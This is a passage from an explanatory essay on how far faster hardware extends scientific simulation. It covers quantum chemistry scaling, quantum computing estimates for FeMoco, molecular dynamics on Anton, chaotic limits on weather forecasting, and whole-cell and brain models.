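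CCSD(T) has improved even more. Electrons mostly avoid others nearby, so a program can treat distant pairs crudely or skip them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, tested such a local version of CCSD(T) on chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms. By the N⁷ rule, the longest chain should need 6⁷, or about 280,000, times as much computation as the shortest. The actual computation grew almost in proportion to length, so the ratio was closer to six. For chains of up to 20 carbon atoms, where measurements exist, the error per carbon atom stayed constant. Local CCSD(T) can handle thousands of electrons on a few processor cores. For large systems, the computation needed by some DFT programs also grows linearly.

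For molecules like these, the feasible size grows about as fast as the hardware, which is what Kurzweil's inheritance claim requires. The local methods work best for materials with a band gap and for molecules in which one configuration dominates the wavefunction. They work less well for metals, which have no band gap, and for clusters of iron atoms, in which many configurations can have nearly the same energy. They also have a larger constant c, so they are faster than conventional methods only above a certain size. Even if the error per atom is constant, the error in the total energy grows with the size of the molecule.

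Chemists can also avoid most of the work in FCI, because most configurations contribute almost nothing. In selected configuration interaction, a program starts with a few important configurations and keeps adding those with the strongest links to the ones it already has. Loos and colleagues used it to calculate the energy of propane to within about a thousandth of a kcal/mol, with a fraction of the computation FCI needs. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, applied it to a cluster of two iron and two sulphur atoms. They kept 4.2 million of its 240 million configurations and estimated that the rest contributed less than 0.1 kcal/mol.

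Shortcuts like these make it harder to know when an answer is right. Another widely used method, the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), compresses the wavefunction by keeping only the strongest connections between orbitals. Koh and colleagues checked published DMRG energies for part of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and found some of them too high by as much as 20 kcal/mol. Their own method never gives an energy below the exact one, so any published energy above theirs must be too high. They then showed that DMRG calculations can pass strict tests of convergence while stuck in the wrong state. A much smaller DMRG calculation with a better starting point found the lower energy, so the errors were not due to a lack of computing power.

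### When a ranking is enough

Many users of chemical simulation need to rank candidates, not to know an accurate energy or band gap. A company looking for a solar-cell material, for example, wants to know which candidates to make first. Suppose it has 100,000 crystals with 100 outer electrons each. At the speeds assumed above, GW calculations for all of them would take 19 years. If LDA can first discard the worst 99 percent, running LDA on all of them and GW on the remaining 1,000 would take about 140 days in total. The laboratory would then have to test only the best few. A neural network trained on DFT results could make the first pass even faster. LDA underestimates most band gaps, so part of its error shifts all the candidates in the same direction and doesn't change their order.

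Ranking fails when the candidates differ by less than the part of the error that varies between them. One example is FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon in the enzyme nitrogenase, which bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The electrons on its metal atoms can line up their spins in 35 main patterns, and chemists want to know which has the lowest energy. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, point out that in DFT the order depends heavily on the chosen functional. Recent DFT studies had settled on one pattern as the lowest. With more accurate methods, Zhai and colleagues found at least one other pattern tied with it to within chemical accuracy. This other pattern belongs to a family that most earlier DFT calculations had not placed among the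 lowest in energy.

They reached this result by turning the calculation into a ranking of candidate states. Their model of FeMoco has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which makes about 4 × 10^35 configurations, far too many for FCI. They reasoned that the molecule has many competing states but that each is fairly simple. They started with 78,750 guesses about the spins and charges of the metal atoms, used Hartree-Fock to reduce them to 840, and then applied increasingly accurate versions of coupled cluster to fewer and fewer candidates. They added large DMRG calculations for the best ones.

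Even then, the last step in accuracy needed too much computing to do directly. Their largest DMRG calculation used about 635,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) and ended almost 9 kcal/mol above their best estimate of the true energy. They calculate that getting within 1 kcal/mol the same way would take 4.08 billion core-hours, about 6,400 times as many. If the computing power available at a given cost doubled every two years, an increase that large would take 25 years. Instead, they ran a series of smaller calculations and extrapolated the trend, using about 2.8 million core-hours in total. The resulting energy has an estimated uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol, though no theory guarantees that the extrapolation is right.

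### Could quantum computers change the exponent?

FeMoco is also the standard test problem for quantum computers. As recently as January 2025, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* called conventional methods inadequate for it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which obey the same physics as electrons. Describing the state of n qubits on a conventional computer takes 2^n numbers, so 152 qubits, two per orbital, can hold any state of the FeMoco model.

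In the leading algorithm, quantum phase estimation, the machine starts from an approximate state of the molecule and lets the qubits evolve as the electrons would. The state goes through a repeating cycle whose speed depends on its energy, and the machine measures that speed. Each run picks out one of the molecule's exact states at random. The chance of getting the lowest-energy state equals that state's share, or weight, in the starting state. If the weight is one in a thousand, finding the lowest-energy state takes about a thousand runs.

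In their main forecast, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the number of operations in one run on a quantum computer grows as N³, against 4^N for FCI on a conventional one. The first quantum algorithms grew as N^10 and the best algorithms of earlier years as N^5, so the exponent has fallen for quantum methods too. But quantum operations are slow, expensive and prone to error. They estimate that the same money buys about 10^13 times as many operations on conventional chips. This estimate credits an Nvidia H100 with 10^15 operations per second, a speed it reaches only with low-precision numbers, so the gap in precise arithmetic is probably smaller. The quantum computer breaks even at the size where 10^13·N³ equals the number of operations a conventional method needs, which is about 29 orbitals for FCI and about 1,800 for CCSD(T), before counting the extra work that high precision requires.

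Allowing for progress in both classical and quantum hardware, they expect quantum computers to become faster for some FCI problems around 2032 and for some CCSD(T) problems around 2036. They would not overtake MP2 until after 2050, and would never overtake DFT, whose run time grows as N³, as that of the quantum algorithms does. If quantum algorithms improve to N², they would overtake MP2 in 2038. These dates depend on manufacturers' plans and on the textbook exponents of conventional methods. Where local CCSD(T) works and its run time grows almost linearly, quantum computers scale worse and may never catch up. The most promising targets for quantum computers are therefore small and medium-sized molecules in which no single electron configuration dominates, often because they contain metals.

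Researchers dispute whether the advantage would be exponential even there. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of this in typical chemical problems and found none. A fast quantum calculation needs a good starting state, but in iron-sulphur clusters the weight of the best single configuration fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, and for FeMoco it was only about one in ten million. Chemists could use a conventional computer to prepare a better starting state, but a conventional method good enough for that may also be good enough to find the energy. Lee and colleagues also found that conventional approximations seem to need only polynomial time for several kinds of molecules and materials. They did not prove that this holds everywhere, and they allow that particular problems might still give an exponential advantage. A polynomial advantage could also be useful, since reducing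 the scaling from N⁷ to N³ can shorten a calculation from millennia to days.

The later work on FeMoco supports their argument about starting states. Zhai and colleagues found that their best simple configuration had an overlap of up to 0.45 with their most accurate wavefunction, so the quantum calculation would need a few runs rather than millions. (They count all states within 1 kcal/mol of the lowest as correct, which makes the task easier.) The insight that made the conventional calculation possible would also speed up the quantum one. In *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry*, Genin, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested the boundary differently, by running an algorithm designed for quantum computers on conventional processors. They found that compounds of metals with organic molecules remain tractable on conventional processors up to about 200 logical qubits (qubits protected against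 errors). FeMoco's orbitals take 152 qubits to represent, which is below that number, although a full quantum calculation needs additional qubits for its working.

Estimates of how large a machine is needed have fallen quickly. The machine needs many more physical qubits than logical ones, because each logical qubit combines many physical qubits to detect errors. The first two rows below are estimates by Low and colleagues, restated in *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026). The next two are from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026).

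| Estimate | Orbitals in the FeMoco model | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues | 76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

Kroell and colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, which are designed to almost never have one of the two main kinds of error. Their low qubit counts depend on a rate of about 10^-16 for that kind of error. At a rate of 10^-11, the 54-orbital model would need about 12,000 qubits. Koh and colleagues assume trapped ions and include in their count the extra ions that carry signals between modules. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2025)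 covers a different problem, turning carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, and gives a running time of about one day, down from an earlier estimate of 22 years. All of these figures are calculated for machines that nobody has built.

Conventional computers are also getting better at simulating FeMoco. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the American supercomputer Frontier could repeat their FeMoco extrapolation in under a minute and do the direct DMRG calculation in 22.9 hours. They assume that the program uses the machine's full speed, which simulations rarely come near, so the real times would be considerably longer.

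Koh and colleagues compared the cost of quantum and conventional computing, assuming that an hour on a quantum computer with millions of qubits would cost $7,000, the current rate for reserving a 36-qubit IonQ machine. Even at that very generous price, conventional computers were at least five times cheaper for six of the seven molecules they studied. For the seventh, FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the conventional cost.

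A molecule's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to simulate. To compete, a quantum computer could cost no more than 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, but about $170 an hour for a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms with 36 orbitals. A forecast based only on N and an exponent would put the two in the wrong order. Koh et al. and Gundlach et al. both suggest that quantum computers may be more useful for simulating how electrons move over time than for finding the lowest energy of electrons at rest.

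## Simulated time and chaos: moving molecules and weather

The chemistry calculations mostly gave the energies of molecules at rest. To show a protein folding or a storm forming, a program has to follow the system through time in steps. The steps must run in order, so extra processors help only within each step. In many systems, small errors also grow exponentially as the simulation goes on.

### One step of molecular dynamics

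In molecular dynamics, a program treats atoms as small balls that obey Newton's laws. At every step it works out the force F on each atom, then updates the atom's velocity v and position x over a short time Δt:

new v = v + (F/m)·Δt

new x = x + (new v)·Δt

Here m is the atom's mass. The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas that chemists fit to experiments and quantum calculations. Force fields for biology usually add up three kinds of force, as Shaw, Dror and colleagues explain in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*. Bonded atoms pull on each other somewhat like balls on springs, van der Waals forces act between close neighbours, and electric forces act between all charged atoms and fade slowly with distance. A million atoms form 500 billion pairs, and computing every electric force directly would take an amount of computation that grows as N². Programs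 instead calculate only nearby pairs one by one and treat the distant ones together on a grid, which makes the computation nearly proportional to N. The number of atoms a program can simulate therefore grows almost in proportion to the speed of the hardware.

Simulated time is harder to extend because the steps are short. A hydrogen atom vibrates against the atom it is bonded to about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). With the update rule above, any step longer than the period divided by π, about 3 femtoseconds, makes the vibration grow until the simulated molecule flies apart. Programs therefore use steps of 1 femtosecond, or 2 if they hold the lengths of these bonds fixed. Many proteins take about a millisecond to fold, so simulating the process takes 5 × 10^11 steps of 2 femtoseconds. A computer that did a thousand steps per second would need 16 years to finish.

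### Long runs and large runs

The computer scientist David E. Shaw built a series of machines called Anton to compute each time step faster. The first began work in October 2008 with 512 custom chips. Its processors exchanged messages in tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster. One step in simulating a standard test protein took 15.4 microseconds on Anton and 88.5 milliseconds on a single core of a good conventional processor. Shaw and his colleagues simulated 1,031 microseconds of the motion of a small protein called BPTI in water. The longest earlier simulation of this kind had covered 10 microseconds.

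That machine covered more than 15 microseconds a day. C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012) puts the size of such systems at tens of thousands of atoms. Shaw and Moraes's *Anton 3* (2021) reports that the third machine in the series simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day. In about twelve years the number of atoms rose by a factor of tens, but the simulated time per day rose only about sevenfold. This comparison understates the gain in speed a little, because the newer machine would run a smaller system faster.

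Other groups have simulated larger systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Breaking benchmarks* describes a test in which the Frontier supercomputer simulated 466 billion atoms of water and filled 95 percent of its memory. Suo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy*, report simulating 1.62 trillion atoms on 45,000 graphics processors, with forces from a learned model. When they enlarged the system and the machine together, which is the favourable case Gustafson described, each processor kept 86.9 percent of its original speed.

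But such runs can cover only a short span of simulated time. Each of those processors had to move 36 million atoms. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports a speed of 100 million atom-steps per second on one graphics processor, where an atom-step moves one atom by one step. At that speed, each step of the trillion-atom system would take 0.36 seconds, a nanosecond would take about four days, and a millisecond would take over 11,000 years. *Supercomputing in the biological sciences* (Sanbonmatsu, 2024) notes that the first billion-atom simulations in biology, of a gene and of the virus that causes COVID-19, covered only a few nanoseconds.

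### Extrapolating to a whole cell

In 2006 the Zurich chemist Wilfred van Gunsteren and his colleagues extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when molecular dynamics would reach future milestones. Andrew White, a chemical engineer who works on AI for science, has estimated the size of two larger goals without giving dates for them. One is simulating a minimal cell, a bacterium from which biologists have removed nearly every gene it doesn't need.

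Multiplying the number of atoms by the simulated time gives a rough measure of the work. Anton 3 simulates a million atoms for 100 microseconds in a day, which is 100 atom-seconds. The last column shows how long each job would take at that rate, if the machine could hold the system in memory and divide the work perfectly.

| Goal | Atoms | Simulated time | Atom-seconds | Time at Anton 3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
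| Protein in water (van Gunsteren, 2029) | 10^4 | 1 millisecond | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| *E. coli* bacterium (van Gunsteren, 2034) | 10^11 | 1 nanosecond | 100 | 1 day |
| Mammalian cell (van Gunsteren, 2056) | 10^15 | 1 nanosecond | 10^6 | 27 years |
| Human body (van Gunsteren, 2172) | 10^27 | 1 second | 10^27 | 3 × 10^22 years |
| Minimal cell (White) | 6 × 10^9 | 1 millisecond | 6 × 10^6 | 164 years |
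| Human cell (White) | 10^14 | 24 hours | 9 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^14 years |

Van Gunsteren's four dates fit a doubling of feasible work every 20 months. So far the field is well ahead of that schedule. Anton reached the first milestone in 2009, twenty years early. By 2021 Anton 3 could do as much work in a day as the second milestone requires, and the two largest runs have passed 10^11 atoms, although neither contained a bacterium. Starting from the work Anton 3 could do in 100 days in 2021, the same doubling rate would make White's minimal cell feasible around 2036 and his human cell soon after 2100.

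The date for the human cell is not believable, because a total of atom-seconds ignores the fact that the steps must run one after another. If engineers could build an Anton 3 with 6,000 times as many chips and keep its speed, it would finish the minimal cell's millisecond in ten days. A machine with enough chips for the human cell would still simulate only 100 microseconds a day, so 24 hours of the cell's life would take 2.4 million years. To finish within a year, it would have to complete each step in 0.7 picoseconds. Light travels about 0.2 millimetres in that time, so no signal could cross even one chip. More hardware of any kind cannot solve this problem, but a method that covers more simulated time in each step could.

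Sanbonmatsu's estimates for atom-by-atom simulation are just as discouraging. She calculates that a 10-exaflop supercomputer would take about 10^16 years to simulate ten days of a cell's life, roughly four times the figure in the table's last row scaled to ten days. She also writes that a current exascale machine, which has simulated a virus for nanoseconds, would need to be ten billion times faster to simulate it for three hours. Three hours is ten billion times one microsecond, so if the machine has simulated only a few nanoseconds, the speedup needed is hundreds of times larger than she states.

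### What the extrapolations leave out

These estimates leave out chemical reactions, because an ordinary force field fixes which atoms are bonded. A living cell constantly breaks and makes bonds, and simulating that requires quantum mechanics for the electrons. insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024) reports such a simulation of a 1,496-atom protein fragment, which ran 25,000 steps a day on 1,024 nodes of the Perlmutter supercomputer. If each step covers 1 femtosecond, simulating a millisecond at that rate would take about 110,000 years. Programs can restrict the quantum treatment to the few atoms that are reacting, which avoids most of the computation if chemists know in advance where the reaction will happen.

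Errors in the force field also matter more in longer runs. If an energy barrier is 1 kcal/mol too low, a protein can fold five times too fast even though the simulation is stable. When Anton first simulated a millisecond, Shaw and colleagues had checked it against other software and experiments, but they left open whether the usual force fields stay accurate over such long times. They expected the long simulations to help test and improve the force fields.

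Biologists can simulate longer periods by giving up detail. In a coarse-grained model, one bead stands for several atoms, which leaves fewer particles to move and smooths out the fastest motions. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023) describes such a model of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A, with 561 million beads standing for more than six billion atoms. This makes the simulation about a thousand times faster. When the paper came out, the researchers had built the starting arrangement but could not yet run the simulation because of software problems with so many particles. They hoped to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds, and expected that even then the cell as a whole would depend on its starting arrangement. The model does not include chemical reactions.

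BioExcel, a European centre for biomolecular software, has since worked on these problems. The program could number at most about 179 million particles, took up to 20 minutes to read one snapshot, and lost accuracy because it stored numbers with too few digits for distances across a whole cell. The team switched to 64-bit arithmetic and made other repairs, then simulated 100 nanoseconds in the life of a scaled-down version of the cell. The real cell takes 105 minutes to grow and divide, some 63 billion times as long. A kinetic model, which tracks reactions and the numbers of molecules instead of moving every atom, simulates that whole cycle in six days of computing, according to JCVI, the institute that created the cell.

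### How chaos limits a forecast

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after time t is δ·e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Halving the initial error adds (ln 2)/λ to the horizon, the time the error takes to double, whether the forecast was already good or bad. To double the horizon, forecasters would have to square the ratio Δ/δ.

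A standard measure of large weather systems is the height at which air pressure falls to half its usual sea-level value. Suppose forecasters know this height today to within 1 metre, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 100 metres. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the horizon of the best forecasts at about ten days and found that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend it by up to five days. Using the full five days, λ is (ln 10)/5, or 0.46 per day, so errors double every day and a half. The formula then gives a horizon of ln(100)/0.46, or ten days, which matches the paper's estimate. An initial error of 50 centimetres would extend the horizon to eleven and a half days, and 10 centimetres would extend it to fifteen.

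### The price of a finer grid

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell change from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues used a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with over 900 million points, spaced about 9 kilometres apart in each of 137 layers. Each step covers 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

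Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of cells, because it doubles the number from north to south and from east to west. The time step usually has to halve as well, because the calculation becomes unstable or inaccurate if the air crosses too many cells in one step. The amount of computation therefore rises eightfold, or sixteenfold if the layers also become half as thick.

Reducing the grid spacing from 9 kilometres to 1 would multiply the computation by 9³, or 729, even without adding vertical layers. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase would take 19 years. The forecast would then need about 17,000 time steps, and the computer would have to complete each one in a fifth of a second to finish in an hour. Zhang and colleagues also used an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, which can represent large thunderclouds directly, but they had enough computing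 resources for only one pair of runs.

If halving the grid spacing also halved the initial error, which is a generous assumption, eight times the computing power would extend the forecast by a day and a half. Each further day would then need four times as much computing power as the day before it. This is exponential growth, as in the last row of the table in the first section. If computing power doubled every two years, forecasts would lengthen by one day every four years, or two and a half days per decade.

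In practice, the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. Zhang and colleagues report that useful forecasts of large weather systems reached 7 days ahead around 1990 and about 10 days thirty years later. For Atlantic hurricanes, the average position error of five-day forecasts in 2016 was smaller than that of two-day forecasts in 1990. Better satellites and better ways of combining their measurements with the model account for part of this progress, and researchers try to separate the contributions by regressing forecast error on computing power. A finer grid does little to reduce the initial error if nobody has measured the air in the new cells.

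### Is two weeks the limit?

With a constant λ, the formula gives no upper limit to the forecast horizon, since each halving of the initial error adds another day and a half. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere does have a limit, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from one size of weather system to systems twice as wide, and that this time is proportional to the two-thirds power of the width, as it is in turbulent air. Each halving of the width then multiplies the time by 0.63. Confining the initial error to smaller and smaller features gives a horizon of 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … days, which never exceeds 13.5 days however fine the measurements are.

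To look for such a limit, Zhang and colleagues treated their model as perfect and ran it several times from almost identical states, with differences a tenth the size of today's initial errors. After 15 days the forecasts had little in common. In one case northern Europe had a severe cold spell, but one run had forecast slightly warmer weather than normal there and extreme cold over most of the United States. The researchers concluded that about two weeks is an inherent limit for forecasting weather at middle latitudes. At a gain of one day per decade, forecasters would take fifty years to reach that limit.

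The origins of the two-week figure are less solid than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report based on extrapolation from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. In Lorenz's own model, errors doubled every two to three days, but the model left out the process that generates most large storms at middle latitudes. His contemporary Joseph Smagorinsky concluded that the limit was "at least 3 weeks", according to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. Later experiments with detailed models gave limits of about 17 days for middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

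Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit using GraphCast, a learned weather model. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error after ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. Ordinary 32-bit numbers were precise enough for fitting 14 days of weather but not 32 days, because a longer forecast requires finer adjustments to the starting state, as the horizon formula implies.

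This is a hindcast, since nobody can tune today's starting state to weather that has not happened yet. The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent after four days. More basically, learned models may not contain the butterfly effect at all. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather very small initial errors and found that it did not reproduce the rapid early growth seen in physical models. That fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim's result is good evidence against treating two weeks as a proven limit, but weaker evidence that forecasters will ever beat it by much.

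### What remains predictable

Chaos limits forecasts of one particular course of events, but scientists often need an average over many possible ones instead. Nobody can predict the weather in Paris on a given day in 2050, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate is an average over many possible sequences of weather, and it depends mainly on lasting conditions such as sunlight, oceans and greenhouse gases. Forecasters already use averages at shorter range. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states and average the results, which cancels part of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that this extends useful forecast skill to about 23 days.

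Molecular dynamics has always relied on averages. In a liquid, a small difference in the atoms' paths grows by a factor of e roughly every picosecond. With a rounding error in the sixteenth digit, the atoms' positions can be predicted for only ln(10^16), or about 37, picoseconds. Beyond that, even Anton's millisecond run did not predict where any real atom would be. Such a run can still show which shapes a protein takes most often and how often it changes between them. For the same reason, chaos is a poor argument against simulating a cell or a brain. The simulation would have to behave as a real cell or brain might, but it would not have to repeat the motions of a particular one.

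When only an average is needed, many short simulations run in parallel can also replace some of the sequential steps. If a protein folds on average once per millisecond, and can do so at any moment, each run of 10 microseconds has about a 1 percent chance of including a folding. A thousand such runs on separate computers should produce about ten foldings, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But, as with random sampling in GW calculations, one more decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many runs. The method fails if folding has to pass through several slow stages, because the short runs may all end before the protein folds.

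Sanbonmatsu points out that short runs can give consistent but wrong results because none of them lasted long enough to show a slow change. For example, a hundred runs of 10 milliseconds might agree about a process that takes ten minutes, and longer runs on a later machine might contradict them all. She also finds present runs far too short for the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, which has 2 to 5 million atoms including its surrounding water. Its important movements take a tenth of a second or more, so even a minimal sample needs a total of one second of simulated time, while the best simulations reach about a millisecond. Special sampling methods, which push the molecule out of shapes it has already explored and then correct for the pushes, gain a factor of about 25, which still leaves the sample 40 times too small. Coarse-grained models of the ribosome produce a large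 enough sample, with hundreds of complete movements, but only by having the known final shape built into the forces.

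## Cells and brains: what is missing besides computing power

Missing data now holds back modellers of cells and brains more often than slow computers do. The kinetic model of the minimal cell runs far faster than an atom-by-atom simulation because it needs only a few numbers for the speed of each chemical reaction, but researchers have to measure or guess them. Brain models similarly leave out most of the chemistry inside a neuron, so they need numbers for how strongly neurons act on one another.

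### Building a cell from reaction rates

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. A common formula for the number of reactions per second is

v = k·E·S / (K + S)

Here E is the number of copies of the enzyme, S is the concentration of the substance it works on, k is the maximum number of reactions one copy can carry out per second, and K is the concentration at which it works at half that speed. If a cell has 1,000 copies, k is 10 and S equals K, the cell carries out 5,000 of these reactions a second. A program calculates the rates of all the reactions, updates the amounts of every substance over a short time step, and repeats. A cell has only a few copies of each gene, which makes averages misleading, so for genes the program simulates individual events at random. If a copy of a gene's message has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each second, the program in effect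 picks a random number from 1 to 100 every second and removes the copy if the number is 1.

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, described what was arguably the first model to cover a whole cell. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down RNA, and gave each its own sub-model because no single kind of mathematics suited them all. For metabolism, they avoided needing most of the rate constants by looking for the set of reaction rates that would let the cell grow fastest on the available nutrients. They assumed that the processes hardly affect one another within a second, so the program runs all 28 separately for one simulated second, combines the results, and repeats this until the cell divides.

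According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the team took more than 1,900 measured parameters from over 900 publications, and the program fills nearly 3,000 pages. Some measurements contradicted each other, so the team had to decide which numbers to change. For example, the published DNA content of one cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome.

The model reproduced the bacterium's doubling time and chemical composition, but Karr and colleagues had used those data to tune it, so independent data are a better test. Simulated sugar flowed through the main pathway over 100 times faster than through two side pathways, in line with earlier measurements. In a loose test against a different species, *E. coli*, the simulated concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of the measured ones for every substance in one data set and for 70 percent of substances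 in a newer one. The model also correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without a particular gene for 79 percent of genes.

The simulation also produced a pattern that nobody had built into it. The time cells waited before copying their DNA varied by 64 percent, but the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9 percent, because cells that started late had stockpiled more building blocks and so copied their DNA faster.

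Simulating one cell took about a day on one processor core, according to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*. At that rate, the 3,203 cells in the 2012 study would have taken about 25 days on the team's modest 128-core cluster. A bigger computer would not have fixed the model's main omission, which was missing genes. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* counts 401 genes in the model. The cell's other 124 genes do nothing in the simulation, mostly because biologists did not know what they do in the real cell.

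### A cell with fewer unknowns

One way to have fewer unknown genes is to build a cell with fewer genes. JCVI-syn3A, the minimal cell, has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 87 of these proteins, about 19 percent, have unclear functions, compared with 38 percent of genes in *E. coli*. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identified 30 genes of unclear function that the cell cannot live without.

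Thornburg and colleagues took most of their reaction rates from related organisms and scaled most of the starting concentrations from *E. coli*. They also changed some values measured in the minimal cell itself. Experiments had found 227 copies of an enzyme that splits sugar molecules, and the team raised this to 775 to match the enzyme's concentration in *E. coli*. In the simulation this enzyme nearly always works at full speed and limits how fast the cell breaks down sugar, so the change multiplied that limit by 3.4. The low count may have been a measurement error, but the simulated cell's energy supply now depends partly on a number from another species.

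Of 207 simulated cells, 174 completed a cycle. The other 33 ran out of a substance needed to take up glucose. The healthy ones doubled their surface in 97 minutes on average, while real populations double in 105. The model did not reproduce how fast-growing cells copy their DNA. A bacterium starts copying its circular chromosome at one point, the origin, and finishes on the opposite side, the terminus. The team measured more than three origins per terminus in fast-growing cells, so the cells must begin a second round of copying before the first has finished. The model did not allow this, so its ratio of origins to termini could never exceed two.

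These simulations assumed that the cell's contents were evenly mixed. A second version tracked where the large molecules were, but simulating 20 minutes took 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor, and the team ran it for only eight cells. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) extended the model to the full cell cycle, including growth and division, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. The new model matches the measured ratio of DNA replication origins to termini. According to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real cycle's length. That is impressive, but it was not a blind prediction, because the researchers used imaging data to constrain the cell's growth and repeatedly refined the model against experiments.

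Simulating one cell took six days on two graphics processors. Colossus, with its 200,000 AI chips, could in principle simulate 100,000 such cells at once. That would give excellent statistics on how cells differ by chance, but it would not reveal what even one unknown gene does.

Borrowed numbers can also determine a result almost directly. In *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up to the 2026 model, the simulated cell copies DNA at 100 letters per second, a rate measured in another *Mycoplasma* species. At that rate, copying both halves of the 543,000-letter chromosome at the same time takes 45 minutes, and in the simulation copying runs from minute 5 to minute 50. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* found a similar problem in two earlier spatial models of such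 cells. Their builders had placed the ribosomes first and then threaded the DNA through all the remaining space, so the chromosome was bound to fill the cell. They had left out the proteins and electrical forces that might spread it out in real cells.

### Why trial and error cannot replace measurement

A faster computer could try many values for the missing parameters and keep those that fit. The DREAM8 challenge tested how well this works by asking teams to recover parameters in a modified version of the *M. genitalium* model. If ten parameters are unknown and a team tries ten values of each, there are 10^10 combinations. At one core-day per run, all 13.8 million cores of LineShine would need two years to test them. The number of combinations again grows exponentially, here with the number of unknown parameters, so twelve unknowns would take two centuries.

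Better search methods avoid testing every combination, but they cannot distinguish two sets of numbers that fit the data equally well. If an enzyme has far more of the substance it acts on than it can process, S is much larger than K and the formula above reduces to v = k·E. Doubling k and halving E then leaves the rate unchanged. To learn which pair is right, a biologist has to count the enzyme molecules or test the enzyme in isolation. The difference matters for predicting what happens if a drug blocks half the copies or a gene makes more of them.

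Researchers have also begun to train neural networks as "virtual cells" that predict a cell's response without a list of its chemical reactions. These networks also depend on laboratory data.

### How much detail a brain simulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

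Nobody knows how finely a program must represent the brain to achieve this. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation that estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at each level of detail. The last column below shows how long it would take for the world's fastest computer to reach that speed if the record doubled every two years from LineShine's 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

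| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP per second | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and how strong its connections are | 10^18 | 0 |
| Electrophysiology | Electric currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 24 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 | 44 |
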